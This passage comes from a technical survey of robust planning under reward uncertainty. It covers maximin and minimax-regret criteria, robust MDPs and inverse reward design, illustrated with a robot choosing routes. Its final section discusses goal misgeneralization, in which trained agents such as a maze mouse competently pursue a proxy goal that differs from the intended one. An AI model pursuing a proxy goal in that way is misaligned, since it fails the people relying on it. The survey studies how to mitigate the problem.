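$$\max_{\eta,\, z} \ z \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \le R_i \cdot \eta \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \eta \text{ achievable}.$$

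The variable $z$ is the guaranteed value. If the feasible set is itself a polytope, it contains infinitely many rewards, but a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, so the corners are enough. There may be too many corners to list as well. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the standard remedy, which is to replace the opponent's problem with its dual. For a bounded set $\mathcal{F} = \{R : CR \le d\}$,

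$$\min_{CR \le d} R \cdot \eta \ = \max_{y \ge 0,\ C^\top y = -\eta} -d \cdot y.$$

Each entry of $y$ measures how much the guarantee would fall if its corresponding constraint on the reward were loosened by one unit. Both players' problems are now maximisations, and they combine into a single linear programme over $\eta$ and $y$.

General-purpose solvers are slow on large maps. McMahan and colleagues therefore keep short lists of policies and cost vectors. They repeatedly solve the small game limited to those lists and add each side's best reply to the other's current strategy, stopping when neither reply is new. Finding the planner's best reply is an ordinary shortest-path problem. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, this method took 18.3 seconds. Solving the linear programme directly took 8,713 seconds, partly because the solver ran low on memory.

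If the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded, the order of the moves makes no difference:

$$\max_\pi \min_{R \in \mathcal{F}} J_R(\pi) = \min_{R \in \mathcal{F}} \max_\pi J_R(\pi).$$

A reward that attains the minimum on the right is an equilibrium reward. The maximin policy is optimal under it, but other policies with much worse guarantees may be optimal too, so an ordinary planner given this reward may return one of those. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. An agent that always takes the same action may earn nothing, while one that tosses a fair coin at every step earns half a unit per step on average under either reward. If the set also includes the mixtures of the two rewards, the equilibrium reward is half a unit for each action. Every policy is optimal under that reward, so a planner could return one that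 earns nothing in the worst case.

The same problem arises with the robot's rectangle. The reward with $g = 7$ and $m = 4$ is an equilibrium reward because the lowest route cost under it is 11. But all four routes cost 11 under that reward, so it gives the robot no reason to prefer one over another. In general, maximin planning produces a policy that no single reward can replace. The policy may have to be random, in which case the guarantee applies to the average over coin tosses, not to each trip.

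The agent in this game doesn't learn about the reward as it acts. If the agent in the two-action example could see what it earns, it could try one action and then stick with whichever is better. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this raises the guarantee from 5 to 9.5. The gain disappears if the set includes the mixtures, because the opponent can choose the midpoint, which leaves the agent nothing useful to learn. Grand-Clément shows that for convex sets in general, seeing the rewards does not improve the guarantee.

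### Worst cases over an expert's feasible set

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applies maximin to rewards inferred from an expert. It assumes that the expert falls short of the best policy by at most $\epsilon$. This gives one inequality for every policy, which is far too many to write down, so the algorithm generates only the ones it needs. To test candidate reward weights, it finds the best policy under them. If that policy beats the expert by more than $\epsilon$, the weights don't fit, and the policy supplies an inequality they violate. With this test, the ellipsoid method, a general algorithm for convex problems, finds the maximin policy in polynomial time. In a faster approximate version, the two players repeatedly respond to each other's past choices, with some noise added. After $T$ rounds, its guarantee falls short of the best possible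 by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

In one experiment, the expert crossed a 10 by 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50 by 50 grid that contained a fifth. The maximin policy avoided the new terrain completely and used the others in roughly the expert's proportions. This matches the outcome of the robot's mud problem, and it follows largely from the rule, because the opponent can give any terrain missing from the demonstrations the worst weight that the bounds allow. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm works on a large map, but gives no evidence about whether unfamiliar terrain tends to be bad.

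More demonstrations make the agent less cautious. Huang and colleagues placed an unfamiliar block on each side of the centre in a task where a cart balances a pole. They first gave the agent demonstrations from an expert who had seen only the left-hand block and avoided it, and the agent kept away from both blocks. When they added demonstrations from a second expert, who had moved freely past the right-hand block, the agent began to use that side too.

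### An opponent who can choose afresh in each state

So far the opponent has had to pick one reward for the whole trip. Much of the work on robust MDPs, which are MDPs with uncertain parameters, gives the opponent more freedom. It deals mainly with uncertain transition probabilities. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) point out that estimates of these probabilities are often far from accurate and that the best policy can be very sensitive to them. They are also harder to handle than rewards because value is not linear in them. Changing the probabilities in one state alters how often the agent visits all the states that follow. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a proof that the general problem is NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is convex, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

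Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, made the problem manageable with a condition called rectangularity. In its broader form, the condition lets the opponent choose the unknowns in each state separately, whatever it chooses elsewhere. (Iyengar's own version separates the actions in a state as well.) The planner can then work backwards one state at a time, as in ordinary dynamic programming:

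$$V(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)} \ \min_{(R_s,\, \tau_s) \in \mathcal{U}_s} \ \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R_s(a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau_s(s' \mid a)\, V(s')\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}_s$ contains the rewards and transition probabilities that the opponent may choose in state $s$.

Letting the opponent choose separately at each crossing can make the robot too pessimistic. This doesn't happen in the robot's original problem, because the cost of grass puts no limit on the cost of mud. But suppose the engineer learns that the two costs add up to at most 10. An opponent who must commit to one pair $(g, m)$ can no longer give both terrains high costs. Crossing the grass and then the mud costs at most 10, less than the road's 11, so the robot leaves the road twice. An opponent who chooses separately at each crossing sets grass at 9 and mud at 7, though no single reward in the set has both. The robot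 then stays on the road at a cost of 11, although leaving it twice would guarantee a cost of at most 10.

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that, in general, running the backward recursion on a non-rectangular set solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set containing it. When only the reward is uncertain, this extra pessimism has little benefit, because the linear programme doesn't require rectangularity. But Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity the best policy may depend on where the agent starts.

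Gadot and colleagues study the set of all rewards within a distance $\alpha$ of a best guess $R_0$. The worst case then has a simple formula:

$$\min_{\lVert R - R_0 \rVert_2 \le \alpha} R \cdot \eta = R_0 \cdot \eta - \alpha \lVert \eta \rVert_2.$$

The opponent takes the most reward from the state-action pairs that the agent visits most, so a robust policy spreads its visits. Suppose the robot's grass and mud costs can lie anywhere in a disc of radius $\alpha$ around the centroid, $(6, 5)$. Crossing the grass and then taking the road costs up to $10 + \alpha$, so the robot stays on the road once $\alpha$ exceeds 1. Crossing both terrains costs up to $11 + 1.41\alpha$, compared with $11 + 2\alpha$ under a rectangular opponent with the same range for each terrain.

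To compare the two kinds of set, Gadot and colleagues drew 1,000 test rewards from a distribution with correlated errors, unknown to the agent. In the worst 5 per cent of draws, the policy trained on the ball did better on average than the one trained on a rectangular set, and its results depended less on the choice of $\alpha$. They also tried the method on two simulated control tasks with a penalty zone whose extent changed at test time. It beat both standard training and training on varied rewards when the zone had changed a lot. But it also beat standard training when nothing had changed, so they acknowledge that part of its advantage may come from regularisation in general.

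### Doing better than the expert

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the expert's feature totals, so a poor expert produces a poor learner. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, let the learner maximise its worst-case lead over the expert instead:

$$v^* = \max_\pi \min_w \big[w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E\big], \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

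The weights cannot be negative, so the designer must know whether each feature is good or bad and choose its sign so that more of it is never worse. The game's value $v^*$ is at least zero because the order of the moves doesn't affect it, and if the opponent fixes $w$ first, the learner can use the best policy for $w$, which does at least as well as the expert. If some policy collects more of every feature than the expert does, the value is positive and that policy beats the expert whatever the true weights are.

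Syed and Schapire solve the game by repeatedly raising the weights of the features on which the learner does badly and planning again. With $k$ features, the number of rounds grows as $\ln k$, compared with $k \ln k$ for Abbeel and Ng's method. They tested their method in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars a second and left the road 8 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced all of this behavior. Syed and Schapire's method produced a driver that went at medium speed, hit no cars and stayed on the road.

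The learner got the same results with no expert, by maximising its worst-case value. The improvement on the bad driver therefore came from the signs of the features. With a fast expert, the learner kept to the top speed and cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 a second, so the demonstrations did affect the result in that case. If the designer doesn't know the signs, Syed and Schapire recommend including each feature together with its negative. The value of the game is then zero, and the learner goes back to copying the expert.

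Choosing a plan by comparing it with the expert's can also guarantee less than plain maximin does. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the expert's route earns 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while a second route earns 90 under both. Syed and Schapire's rule keeps the expert's route because the second route earns 10 less under the first reward. Maximin selects the second route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70.

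The more rewards the opponent may use, the more closely the learner has to follow the expert. If the opponent can choose any reward with entries between $-1$ and 1, the learner's largest shortfall is

$$\max_{|R(s,a)| \le 1} R \cdot (\eta^E - \eta) = \sum_{s,a} \big|\eta^E(s,a) - \eta(s,a)\big|,$$

which is zero only if the two occupancy measures are identical. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, plays a similar game with neural networks. The opponent is a classifier like the one in adversarial IRL, and the learner earns more for state-action pairs that the classifier attributes to the expert. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes how the order of moves can change here too: either a single classifier catches all the learner's strategies, or some mixture of those strategies fools every classifier.

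The reward in this game is only a training signal. Once the learner has matched the expert, the classifier can do no better than chance and gives every action the same reward, so a planner couldn't use that reward to choose actions in the robot's new yard.

### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

The same caution can apply when an engineer writes the reward by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose a reward that works in the environments they have in mind. The written reward is then a proxy for what the designer wants, and it carries information only about those environments. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature totals of a robot that follows the written weights $\tilde w$ in training. If the true weights are $w$, the probability that the designer writes $\tilde w$ is

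$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more skilful designer. Bayes' theorem turns this into a posterior over the true weights. The exact calculation has to consider every reward the designer could have written and solve a planning problem for each, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One of their approximations treats the written reward as $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces and runs maximum-entropy IRL on them.

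Suppose the robot's engineer sets the penalty for mud to 0 because the old yard has no muddy route. Any other penalty would have produced the same behaviour there, so the posterior for mud is as wide as the prior. Planning with the posterior mean would discard this uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample rewards from the posterior and plan for the worst of them.

They tested this on grids where the designer had considered dirt, grass and a target but forgotten lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature that detected lava. A robot that optimised the written reward could drive through the lava, while the cautious robot reliably went round it. In a harder version, the robot saw only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. The method still worked almost as well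 if the designer had fitted the reward directly to those measurements. It did much worse if the designer had first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

The planner can look for the worst sample over the whole trip or separately at each step, and the separate version amounts to a rectangular opponent. It worked substantially better, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because they had only a limited number of samples. Suppose the robot draws only two samples of the terrain costs from its posterior, $(9, 1)$ and $(3, 7)$. Over the whole trip, crossing both terrains costs 10 under either sample, so the robot leaves the road twice, although the true total could be 19. When the planner takes the worst sample at each step, the costs are 9 and 7, for a total of 16, and the robot stays on the road. The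 extra pessimism makes up for bad combinations that the samples missed.

The planner also needed a reference point. Suppose the robot must choose between two actions, and the designer has scaled the features so that the second action has a value of zero under every sample. The robot will then choose the first action only if it is better under all the samples. Had the designer set the first action's features to zero instead, the robot would have favoured that one. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so it should not affect the choice. (Planning with the average reward does not have this problem, because a constant shift leaves the ranking alone.)

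Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried subtracting the value of three references: the starting state, the average features seen in training, and a quantity that reflects the total reward available on the map. A very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is when the starting state is the reference. The training average gave the best results, probably because the test maps usually had a route much like those in training. They expected the best reference to vary from case to case.

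### The value of a guaranteed floor

If the true reward is in the set, a maximin policy never has a lower value than its guarantee, and no one has to supply probabilities. As with the ditch, this matters most when the robot repeats the same trip.

The guarantee can make the robot give up a large possible gain to avoid a small possible loss. Suppose the engineer knows that the penalty for mud is between 0 and 4.1. Driving through the mud might save the robot 4 and would lose it at most 0.1, but the robot still goes round because the rule considers only the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

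If the set of rewards is unbounded, the guarantee can be empty. Constant rewards fit any optimal expert, however negative they are, so every policy's lowest value is minus infinity and the rule gives no basis for choosing between policies. The robot avoids this problem only because the example fixes the penalty for road. Its guarantee of 11 would still hold if the penalties for grass and mud had no upper bounds, but it would have no guarantee if the penalty for road were unbounded too.

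One reply is to measure value relative to a policy $\pi_0$ that people already know to be safe:

$$\max_\pi \min_{R \in \mathcal{F}} \big[J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0)\big].$$

The safe policy $\pi_0$ scores zero under every reward, so the chosen policy is never worse than $\pi_0$, even if the set of rewards is unbounded. Constant rewards cancel out. If the robot's safe route is the road, crossing the grass might save 4 but might lose 2, so the robot stays on the road.

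But if the engineer had named the grass-then-road route as the safe one, the robot would have kept to that, because switching to the road would lose 4 if the penalty for grass is only 3. The robot keeps to whichever of the four routes is the reference, because each is the only best route under some reward in the rectangle, and any departure from it would lose value under that reward. The comparison therefore cannot show that a reference is safe. The operator's record could support the choice in the old yard, but the engineer needs other evidence in the new one.

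Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, do without a fixed reference. They compare a policy with the best one under each reward, so a policy is penalized only when another would have done better.

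## Minimising the largest regret

Suppose a robot stays on the road, for a total penalty of 11. If the penalties turn out to be 9 for grass and 10 for mud, no other route would have had a lower total. If they turn out to be 3 for grass and 0 for mud, crossing the yard would have had a total of only 3. Worst-case planning gives the road the same score in both cases, but the road's regret is 0 in the first and 8 in the second.

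Regan and Boutilier define their criterion in three stages. Let $\eta$ be the occupancy measure of the policy under judgement and $\eta'$ that of a rival:

$$\text{Reg}(\eta, R) = \max_{\eta'} R \cdot \eta' - R \cdot \eta, \qquad \text{MR}(\eta) = \max_{R \in \mathcal{F}} \text{Reg}(\eta, R), \qquad \text{MMR} = \min_{\eta} \text{MR}(\eta).$$

$\text{Reg}$ is regret as before. $\text{MR}$ is the largest regret an opponent can cause by choosing the reward, and $\text{MMR}$, the minimax regret, is the smallest $\text{MR}$ that any policy achieves. If $\text{MMR}$ equals $\delta$, no policy beats the one that achieves it by more than $\delta$ under any reward in the set. Regan and Boutilier credit minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

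A maximin opponent looks for rewards under which the policy does badly. If the opponent wants to cause regret instead, a reward under which every policy does badly is no use, because the policy then does little worse than the best alternative.

In the training yard, the rule has nothing to decide, because the detour has zero regret under every reward in the rectangle. In the new yard, every route can cause regret. For a fixed route, regret is a convex function of the reward, so its maximum over the rectangle lies at a corner:

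| Route | $g=3,\ m=0$ | $g=3,\ m=10$ | $g=9,\ m=0$ | $g=9,\ m=10$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass, mud | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| grass, road | 4 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| road, mud | 4 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| road, road | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

A robot that has to commit to one route therefore crosses the grass and goes round the mud, with a largest regret of 6. The centroid led to the same route, as expected for crossings like these. Grass can cost up to $g_{\max} - 7$ more than the road, and the road can cost up to $7 - g_{\min}$ more than grass. The option with the smaller of these two largest regrets is also the one with the lower cost at the midpoint of the range.

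### Tossing a coin at each crossing

The robot can do better by randomising. Let $p$ be the probability that it crosses the grass and $q$ the probability that it crosses the mud. At the first crossing, its expected regret is $2p$ if $g = 9$ and $4(1-p)$ if $g = 3$. Raising $p$ increases one and reduces the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. The same reasoning applies to the mud:

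$$2p = 4(1-p) \ \Rightarrow\ p = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad\qquad 6q = 4(1-q) \ \Rightarrow\ q = 0.4.$$

The largest regret is $\tfrac{4}{3}$ at the first crossing and 2.4 at the second. The opponent can choose $g$ and $m$ separately, so the largest total regret is the sum of these two regrets, about 3.73, compared with 6 for the best fixed route.

In general, if the first option can do worse than the second by up to $a$, and the second can do worse than the first by up to $b$, the robot should take the first with probability $b/(a+b)$. If the penalty for mud is between 0 and 4.1, the robot always goes round under maximin planning, but under minimax regret it drives through on 97.6 per cent of trips. If the grass might hide a ditch with a penalty of 100, the largest possible losses are 93 for the grass and 4 for the road, so under minimax regret the robot crosses the grass on about 4 per cent of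 trips, however unlikely the ditch is.

The figure of 3.73 is itself an average over coin tosses. If grass costs 3 and mud 10, about 13 per cent of trips take the road at the first crossing and the mud at the second, and lose 10. Someone who cares about each trip separately should look at the figure of 6. Nor does low regret keep the total cost low. With grass at 9 and mud at 10, the randomising robot pays 14.73 on average, whereas maximin guarantees 11. (The regret figures also depend on which routes are on offer, since a new route can change the best available one.)

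### A planner, an opponent and a growing list of rewards

Written as a single optimisation problem, the task is

$$\min_{\eta,\,\delta}\ \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad R \cdot \eta' - R \cdot \eta \le \delta \ \text{ for every achievable } \eta' \text{ and every } R \in \mathcal{F}, \qquad \eta \text{ achievable}.$$

This is a linear programme with infinitely many constraints. The only constraints that matter are those that pair a corner of $\mathcal{F}$ with its best policy, but there are usually too many corners to list. Regan and Boutilier's test problems had 10 states and 5 actions, with a separate range for each of the 50 rewards, which gives $2^{50}$ corners, or about $10^{15}$.

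The method therefore adds constraints one at a time. A master programme solves the problem for a short list of rewards and rivals. Its $\delta$ is too low at first because the opponent can use only what is on the list. A subproblem then looks beyond the list for the reward and rival that give the current policy the largest regret. If this regret equals $\delta$, the policy is optimal. Otherwise the new pair joins the list and the master programme runs again.

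Suppose the calculation for the robot starts from staying on the road:

| Rewards $(g,m)$ on the list | $p$ | $q$ | Master programme's $\delta$ | True largest regret | Reward to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | – | 8 | $(3,0)$ |
| $(3,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | $(9,10)$ |
| $(3,0),\ (9,10)$ | 1 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 5.2 | $(9,0)$ |
| $(3,0),\ (9,10),\ (9,0)$ | 2/3 | 0.4 | 3.73 | 3.73 | none |

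Three of the four corners are enough to find the answer and prove it optimal.

The master programme is easy to solve. The subproblem is much harder because it has to choose the reward and the rival policy together, and the objective multiplies one by the other. Regan and Boutilier get rid of the product by describing the rival through its value function $V$. With $p_0(s)$ for the probability of starting in state $s$, the opponent solves

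$$\max_{R,\,V,\,I}\ \sum_s p_0(s)V(s) - R\cdot\eta \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \le R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)V(s') + M\big(1 - I_a(s)\big),$$

with $R$ in $\mathcal{F}$. The variable $I_a(s)$ is 1 for the action the rival takes in state $s$ and 0 for the others. $M$ is a number so large that the constraint has no effect on actions the rival doesn't take. For the action it does take, the constraint stops $V(s)$ from exceeding what that action is worth. The yes-or-no variables make this a mixed-integer programme, with one such variable for every state-action pair.

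Regan and Boutilier could compute exact answers only for small problems, but the gap between the two regret figures shrank quickly in the early rounds, so stopping early gave a useful approximation. They also tried letting $I_a(s)$ take fractional values, which turns the subproblem into a linear programme. The resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10 per cent. On a problem with 90 states and 10 actions, each of these computations took less than 3 seconds.

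This shortcut still picks a reward from the feasible set, but not always the worst one, so it can understate the largest regret but never overstate it. A safety guarantee needs an estimate that is never too low. The error mattered less to Regan and Boutilier, who mainly wanted to know which rewards to ask a user about.

### Where the difficulty comes from

A maximin opponent minimises a linear function over a polytope, which is easy. An opponent who maximises regret has to maximise a convex function, which can have a local maximum at each of a huge number of corners. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) cites a 2009 result by Xu and Mannor that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when the reward is uncertain. The problem is much easier if the feasible set is a short list of rewards, because one can solve an ordinary planning problem for each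 reward to find its best value, and then solve a single linear programme.

Oh and Kim's method uses nondominated policies, which are optimal under at least one reward in the set. The opponent's rival is always one of these, since it is the best policy under the reward the opponent picked. The minimax-regret policy can also be a random mixture of nondominated policies, because if the set of rewards is convex, any policy that is optimal under none of them does worse than some such mixture under every reward in the set. With a complete list of nondominated policies, the opponent's hard problem splits into one small linear programme for each policy.

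Finding the list is then the slow part. Oh and Kim divide the set of rewards into regions, each with its own optimal policy. Their algorithm starts in one region, works out its boundaries, steps across each boundary to find the neighbouring policy, and repeats this until it finds no new policies. In the robot's rectangle, the lines $g = 7$ and $m = 4$ separate four regions, one for each route. The method was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier one by Regan and Boutilier. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, while the earlier method's grew faster, but that number can be enormous.

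Could one avoid all this by working backwards one state at a time, as robust dynamic programming does? Regan and Boutilier thought not, because the opponent could then choose a new reward at each stage. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, found that it works for some problems. They start from a recursion for regret under known parameters. Written for rewards, it is

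$$\text{Reg}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,\text{Reg}(s')\Big].$$

A policy's regret is thus the sum of the losses from its individual actions, each compared with acting optimally from that state on. Their algorithm lets an opponent choose the unknown parameters at each step. They present it as exact when the unknown parameters for different states and actions are independent, even if the transition probabilities are also uncertain.

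In the robot's yard, the penalties for grass and mud are independent, but the method is exact there only among fixed routes. The opponent responds after seeing the robot's action, so randomising doesn't help. The algorithm would return the grass-then-road route, with a regret of 6, even though randomising can lower the regret to 3.73 against an opponent who has to commit to a reward in advance.

If the unknowns depend on one another, the step-by-step opponent becomes too strong. Suppose again that the penalties for grass and mud add up to at most 10. Crossing both then has a largest regret of 3, at $g = 3$ and $m = 7$. An opponent who chooses separately at each crossing can set grass at 9 and mud at 7, which raises the regret to 5. Rigter and colleagues reduce this error by letting the opponent change the parameters only every $n$ steps. A larger $n$ gives a better answer but takes longer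 to compute.

### Preparing more than one policy

Sometimes the uncertainty disappears just before the agent acts. A rescue team may train for several possible layouts of a disaster area and learn which roads are blocked only on arrival. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, ask which $k$ policies to prepare if the team can then use the best of them:

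$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\ \max_{M}\ \min_{i}\ \big[V^*(M) - V(M, \pi_i)\big],$$

where $M$ ranges over a finite list of possible MDPs, which may differ in their transitions as well as their rewards.

If the robot's engineer could measure the terrain before each trip but had approval for only one route, the best choice would be grass then road, with a largest regret of 6. With two approved routes, the engineer should choose the two that cross the grass. The robot would then always make the right choice at the mud and could lose at most 2 at the grass. A third route wouldn't reduce this loss, but having all four would bring it to zero. In Lutz and colleagues' benchmarks, going from one policy to two also always reduced the largest regret the most, often to nearly zero.

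They require each policy to be deterministic and to depend only on the current state. They prove that the problem is NP-hard under these limits, even for a single policy, by building a list of MDPs for which a zero-regret policy exists exactly when a given logical formula has a solution. Their algorithm searches over ways to group the MDPs and over the policy each group will share. It can discard a partial grouping early because adding an MDP to a group never lowers the group's minimax regret.

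None of this helps if the true reward stays unknown, as it does for the robot. But it suggests that learning a little about the true reward just before deployment can help more than finding a cleverer compromise.

### Choosing a reward by its largest error

Minimax regret produces a policy, but an engineer may need a reward, for example to give to a planner that will work on many maps. Lazzati and Metelli apply the same idea to rewards. For a stated use, let $d(R'; R)$ be the error from using $R'$ when the true reward is $R$. They choose the reward whose largest error is smallest:

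$$\hat{R} \in \arg\min_{R'} \ \max_{R \in \mathcal{F}} \ d(R'; R).$$

This is the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set. If $d$ were ordinary distance, it would be the centre of the smallest ball that contains the set.

Minimising the largest regret means choosing the reward whose largest possible error is smallest. For example, a driver doing 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50 may enjoy speeding or may speed only when late. For a day with time to spare, the first reward predicts 100 km/h and the second predicts 50, so choosing either risks an error of 50. A reward that predicts 75 can be wrong by at most 25, so it is the best choice by this measure.

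No reward that predicts 75 is in the feasible set, so the best choice is certainly not the driver's true reward. Whether 75 is sensible depends on the error measure. It is a good guess if being 25 km/h out is half as bad as being 50 out, but it is sure to fail if only an exact prediction is useful.

The reward that minimises the largest regret can lie outside the feasible set, even when that set contains every average of its members. Suppose an agent must choose among three actions. One feasible reward gives them 1, 0 and 0.5, and another gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. Planning with either one risks a regret of 1 if the other is correct. A reward that makes the third action the unique best choice limits the regret to 0.5. No average of the two feasible rewards does that, because the third action is always worth 0.5 and the better of the other two is worth at least as much. At the midpoint all three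 actions tie, so the planner might pick one of the first two and risk a regret of 1.

For planning, Lazzati and Metelli define the error as the regret of the policy the planner returns and assume that the planner breaks ties in the worst way. A reward's largest error is then its exploitability. For the robot, the lowest achievable exploitability is 6. Any reward with $g$ below 7 and $m$ above 4 achieves it, including the centroid $(6, 5)$. No reward lowers an ordinary planner's largest regret to 3.73. The random policy that achieves 3.73 is optimal only for the reward $(7, 4)$, where all four routes tie, so the planner might instead return road then mud, with a regret of up to 10.

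A maximum-entropy planner can do this. At temperature 1, it crosses the grass with probability $2/3$ if $7 - g = \ln 2$, and the mud with probability 0.4 if $m - 4 = \ln 1.5$. The engineer should therefore give it $g = 6.31$ and $m = 4.41$. These numbers are settings for that planner, not estimates of how bad grass and mud are.

### How much a careful choice can save

Let $I$ be the largest error of the best reward, and $D$ the largest error that an arbitrary choice from the feasible set could cause. If the error is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, then $I \ge D/2$, so a careful choice can at most halve the worst case. To see why, take the two feasible rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ that are farthest apart and go from one to the other through $\hat{R}$:

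$$D = d(R_1; R_2) \le d(R_1; \hat{R}) + d(\hat{R}; R_2) \le 2I.$$

The driver example reaches this limit, with $D = 50$ and $I = 25$. If the error is the straight-line distance between rewards with $n$ entries, Jung's theorem gives an upper limit on $I$ of $D\sqrt{n/(2n+2)}$. The worst-case error of the best choice is then at least 29 per cent smaller than $D$.

Regret in planning meets neither condition for the halving bound. Halving every entry of the true reward leaves the best policies unchanged but halves the loss from every mistake. Planning with the halved reward therefore has no error under the original. If planning with a wrong reward loses 1 under the original, it loses 0.5 under the halved one. The error from the original to the halved reward and the error from the halved to the wrong reward then add up to 0.5, which is less than the direct error of 1.

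Without the bound, choosing the reward carefully can remove the whole error. Suppose the agent acts in the expert's own environment, and the feasible set contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. This set includes constant rewards, and a planner that uses one may return the worst policy. If the planner instead uses a reward that makes the expert's policy the only optimal one, it returns that policy, which has no regret under any reward in the set. So $I$ is zero, while $D$ can be as large as the task allows. This is a reason to rule out degenerate rewards.

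The best reward also depends on the use. Suppose the engineer wants to predict the penalty $m$ for a mud cell as well as plan with the randomising planner. If $m$ can be anywhere from 0 to 10, the best prediction is 5, which is wrong by at most 5. The best value for the planner, 4.41, can be wrong by 5.59. The engineer therefore needs two rewards to minimise the largest error in each task. Using one reward for both tasks makes the largest possible error bigger in at least one of them, unless the same reward is best for both.

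Lazzati and Metelli fully work out one application, estimating how much better one policy is than another under the unknown reward. If this difference ranges from $L$ to $H$ over the feasible set, the estimate $(L+H)/2$ minimises the largest error, which is then $(H-L)/2$. Averaging the two rewards that produce the extremes gives a reward under which the difference is exactly $(L+H)/2$. This average is also feasible, because the feasible set is convex here.

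One test used a small simulated road and six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons. Given this feedback, the difference between the policies could be anywhere from $-0.62$ to 1.02, so the best estimate was the midpoint, 0.2. The true value was 0.39. Choosing the midpoint halved the worst-case error to 0.82, as the theory predicts, but the feedback was still too weak to show which policy was better.

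### When the opponent chooses the maze

Minimax regret can also guard against uncertainty about the environment when the reward is known. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that remain competent in new situations but pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In its main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner during training. A mouse that learns to run to the corner does well in training but fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

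Their opponent chooses only the environment, and training supplies the true reward in every maze, including the rare ones where the cheese is not in the corner. The results therefore give no direct evidence about choosing among rewards that fit the same data. To use the method, the robot's engineer would need a simulator that can produce muddy yards and would already have to know the right penalty for mud. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

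A level is one possible environment. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, falls short of the best true return by more than a constant $C$. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment. In the remaining levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.

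Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, that policy may pursue the proxy everywhere and lose more than $\beta C$ on average in deployment. Such a policy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always runs to the corner is at most 0.01 below the best average.

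The second theorem guarantees that a policy whose largest expected regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax value has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any deployment distribution over the same levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in all of them and the minimax regret is zero. A policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero loses at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, however rare.

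The comparison somewhat favours minimax regret, because coming within $\varepsilon$ on the worst level is much harder to achieve in training than coming within $\varepsilon$ on average. The first theorem also shows only that a bad policy can count as nearly optimal, not that training will find one. The experiments test both points.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds, one with cheese in the corner, one with cheese that usually lies on a dish, and one where the mouse collects keys to open chests. In the key world, training levels usually have few keys and many chests, so a mouse can learn to collect keys for their own sake. The team varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and used training sets with none or only distinguishing levels as baselines. Ordinary training sampled levels at random. The regret-based methods kept a store of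 the 4,096 levels where the mouse's regret seemed highest, and trained on those.

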